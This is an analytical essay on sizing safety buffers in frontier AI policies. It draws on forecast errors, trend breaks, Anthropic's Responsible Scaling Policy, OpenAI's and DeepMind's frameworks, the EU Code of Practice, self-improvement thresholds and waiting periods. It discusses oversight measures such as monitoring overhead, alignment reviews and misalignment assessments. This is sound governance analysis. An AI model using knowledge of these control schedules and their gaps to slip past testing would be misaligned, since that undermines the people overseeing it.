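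The arrival of reasoning models shows how much larger forecast errors can be than the scatter around a line fitted later. Extrapolating the trend in ECI records up to June 2024 gives a score of about 129 for September and 130 for December. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, released in those months, scored 7 and 13 points higher. Yet the line fitted in August 2025 passes within 2 points of both models, because the data used to fit it included their scores. Anyone who looked only at the scatter around that line would miss the largest surprise in the series.

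The allowance should therefore come from the errors of past forecasts, including those that missed a trend break. The developer can collect forecasts it made as far ahead as the buffer has to cover, or run back-tests using only the data available at the time. It then chooses an allowance that would have covered most of the results that exceeded their forecasts.

Safety buffers should account for trend breaks, even though they are rare. Suppose a developer finds one break among its last twelve quarterly forecasts. If breaks continue at that rate, a buffer that covers only ordinary errors has about a 29% chance of failing at least once in any given year. To cover 95% of the twelve past errors, the buffer has to cover the largest one. Even that buffer may be too small, because twelve forecasts are too few to establish how large the next break could be.

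### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a numerical buffer. The first version, from September 2023, required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute combined with improvements in algorithms) or after three months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The tests were supposed to ensure that a model at the trigger would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the danger level.

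The sixfold buffer left little time for preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the fourfold increase between tests takes 7.6 months and the sixfold buffer lasts 9.8. If a model narrowly missed the trigger and only compute determined the date of the next test, Anthropic would have had 2.2 months after that test to prepare. If the pace doubled, the compute-based interval between tests would automatically shorten to 3.8 months, but the time left to prepare would fall to 1.1 months, and more frequent testing would not speed up the work on precautions.

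Anthropic found the rules hard to follow. In its 2024 review, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one area it had relied on observations and rough predictions instead of designing tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might later need quantitative predictions.

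In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, explaining that the science of testing was too immature for it to predict the right buffer with confidence. It also extended the fine-tuning interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of improving the tests. Both explanations are reasonable, but uncertainty about the right size is a reason to make a buffer larger. The next versions had no number. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

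GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy was rewritten in February 2026 and now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

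Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For models used only internally, it has 30 days after concluding that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These extra analyses suit sudden jumps better than a fixed schedule, although the 30 days begin only once Anthropic has recognised the jump.

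A surprising capability can also fall outside a safety policy's thresholds, as hacking did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic used its own judgement in withholding the model over its hacking ability, noting that its policy had not required this. The policy's four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking by itself. Anthropic also arranged a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely, the first time it had done so.

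### What other developers and the EU require

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has two main capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

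Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a medium risk. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, the company would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. A surprising release by one company could therefore weaken the precautions at another. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. In August 2026, after the evidence about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again.

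Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold below the danger level, which the company calls a critical capability level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, a later one might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The first version, from May 2024, set a goal of retesting after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced these figures with a general intention to test the most powerful models regularly. The alert threshold acts as a safety buffer, but without a stated interval or pace, outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

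The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has the most explicit rules on forecasting. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must define risk tiers and estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

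The code also requires a safety margin. When setting it, developers must consider how much capabilities could improve after the assessment, whether the tests brought out the model's full abilities, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The last requirement comes close to basing the margin on past forecast errors. But the code gives no formula or minimum size, so two developers with the same record could choose very different margins.

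OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the code and California's law on frontier AI. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

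Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers it met if all of these conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities that it would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
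- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in that year.

The words "or expects" greatly affect the timing. On an index that normally rises 13.6 points a year, doubling the pace adds another 13.6. If the standard error of a forecast is 2.8 points, as it was for the ECI forecast for November 2026, scores would take about five months to move two standard errors above the forecast. Models would have gained 11 points by then. Acting on an expectation avoids this delay, but outsiders may be unable to check the forecast behind it.

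On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's range for the speed-up, published five days earlier, included values below and above a doubling, so the measurements alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

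Anthropic does not have to pause when a model meets the threshold, but it must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. It must also delay development or deployment as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs.

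Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July. It is no longer met if AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays constant or falls, for example because other sources of progress are slowing. This suits the aim of detecting runaway acceleration. But models can also reach a dangerous level of ability at a steady pace, so the threshold cannot replace tests for particular abilities.

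### A waiting period between models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would give developers more time to prepare. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, proposes rules on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

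Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The wait has to be long enough for someone to examine the model. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and METR spent 78 days on its assessment of the company. A 14-day wait is too short for either, a 60-day wait would allow the 30-day review, and a 90-day wait would allow both.

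At the latest doubling time, time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90. A waiting period would reduce that growth but not stop it, because researchers could keep working with older models. A voluntary wait also has no effect on other companies.

### The cost of false alarms

Larger buffers cause more false alarms. On an index that rises 13.6 points a year, adding 5.8 points to the buffer triggers precautions about five months earlier. If no surprise comes, those precautions burden the developer and its users for those five months before they are needed.

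A simple rule for weighing the two errors is to add a precaution early when:

chance of a surprise × harm avoided > cost of acting early

If the chance of a large surprise is one in twelve, a precaution is worth taking only if the harm it would avoid is more than twelve times its cost. Cheap precautions meet this condition much more easily than expensive ones. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Pausing the largest training run costs far more. It therefore makes sense to use several triggers, with a wide buffer for monitoring and a narrower one for stopping a training run.

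David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the burden of mandatory testing is too great. He argued that Amodei's approach would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026). Fortune responded that safety rules have not prevented competition in other industries. For example, San Francisco still has over 3,000 restaurants, though they face more federal, state and local rules than AI companies do at the federal level. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation ends competition, but it does not address China, since restaurants do not have to keep up with foreign rivals.

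Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Amodei's plan is too weak. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

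Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about preparation time. A developer gaining 13.6 points a year needs 3.4 extra points of buffer if adequate precautions take three months to build, and 68 if they take five years. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 totaled 36 points on the public index. No practical buffer could cover five years of preparation, so the developer would have to slow down or stop. Sacks and Lifland reach opposite conclusions, but both doubt that a country can slow down for long on its own.

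### Compute, loss, capability or pace

Anyone writing a safety policy also has to choose what to measure. Training compute is the easiest to predict, because a developer decides how much to use before the run starts. But compute alone is an incomplete guide to ability, as the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla showed. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, but the developer has to estimate how much difference those algorithms make.

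Loss reflects both compute and the quality of pretraining. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend and proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

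A limit on loss would be practical because developers can often predict the loss of a large run to within about 1%. They would know before training whether the model was likely to cross the limit. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The trend break of 2024 came largely from reinforcement learning, so developers using a limit based on loss alone would have had no warning of it.

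Capability tests measure danger more directly, but their results are harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The tests can also become too easy, as METR's original tasks did.

Measuring the pace of progress can reveal a general acceleration even when nobody has thought of the right dangerous ability to test for. But it takes months and, unlike a capability test, doesn't show how close a model is to any particular danger.

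These measures work best together. Before a large run, a developer can use planned compute and predicted loss to schedule tests, then use the results to decide which precautions the model needs. A faster pace is a reason to shorten the interval between tests and enlarge the buffers. Reinforcement learning needs its own test schedule because its effects don't appear in pretraining compute or loss.

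### Does a surprising score mean more danger?

All of these buffers assume that an index or benchmark moves in step with the danger. The AI Digest survey for 2025 is a useful check, because its participants forecast OpenAI's risk ratings as well as benchmark scores. Epoch AI reported these results:

| Risk area | Possible change in rating | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | Yes |
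| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | No result |

The three median forecasts that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but the largest error was on the most serious rating. The same forecasters had predicted the FrontierMath and RE-Bench results almost exactly.

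The biological forecast went wrong partly because a model could reach the high rating in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or it could help someone with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters thought the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI believes they were right. But they misjudged the second condition, which Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met. Epoch AI adds that another study found that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

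In cybersecurity, forecasters underestimated the Cybench score but thought the risk rating would more likely than not increase. In biology, the rating itself surprised them, and the survey had no benchmark that could have helped them anticipate it. A developer that measured its forecast errors only on general benchmarks would have missed this surprise. The allowance for biological risk should come from past errors in predicting biological abilities, such as how much a model improves a non-expert's work in a laboratory.

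A risk rating is the company's judgement of what a model could do, not a measurement of harm, and the company can change the categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so nobody can score the forecast for that category. It chose to handle the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. Harmful manipulation then reappeared as a category in the governance framework of May 2026.

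Benchmarks can also exaggerate a change in danger. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's machine learning problems give clear feedback and rarely require several tasks at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A model could therefore do surprisingly well on RE-Bench and still be unable to automate research.

Anthropic saw a new level of danger in Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but judged its risk profile for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be effectively similar to that of earlier models. Because one model's risks can change so unevenly, a surprising score on a general index is a good reason to test for each specific danger sooner, but the precautions should depend on the results of those tests.
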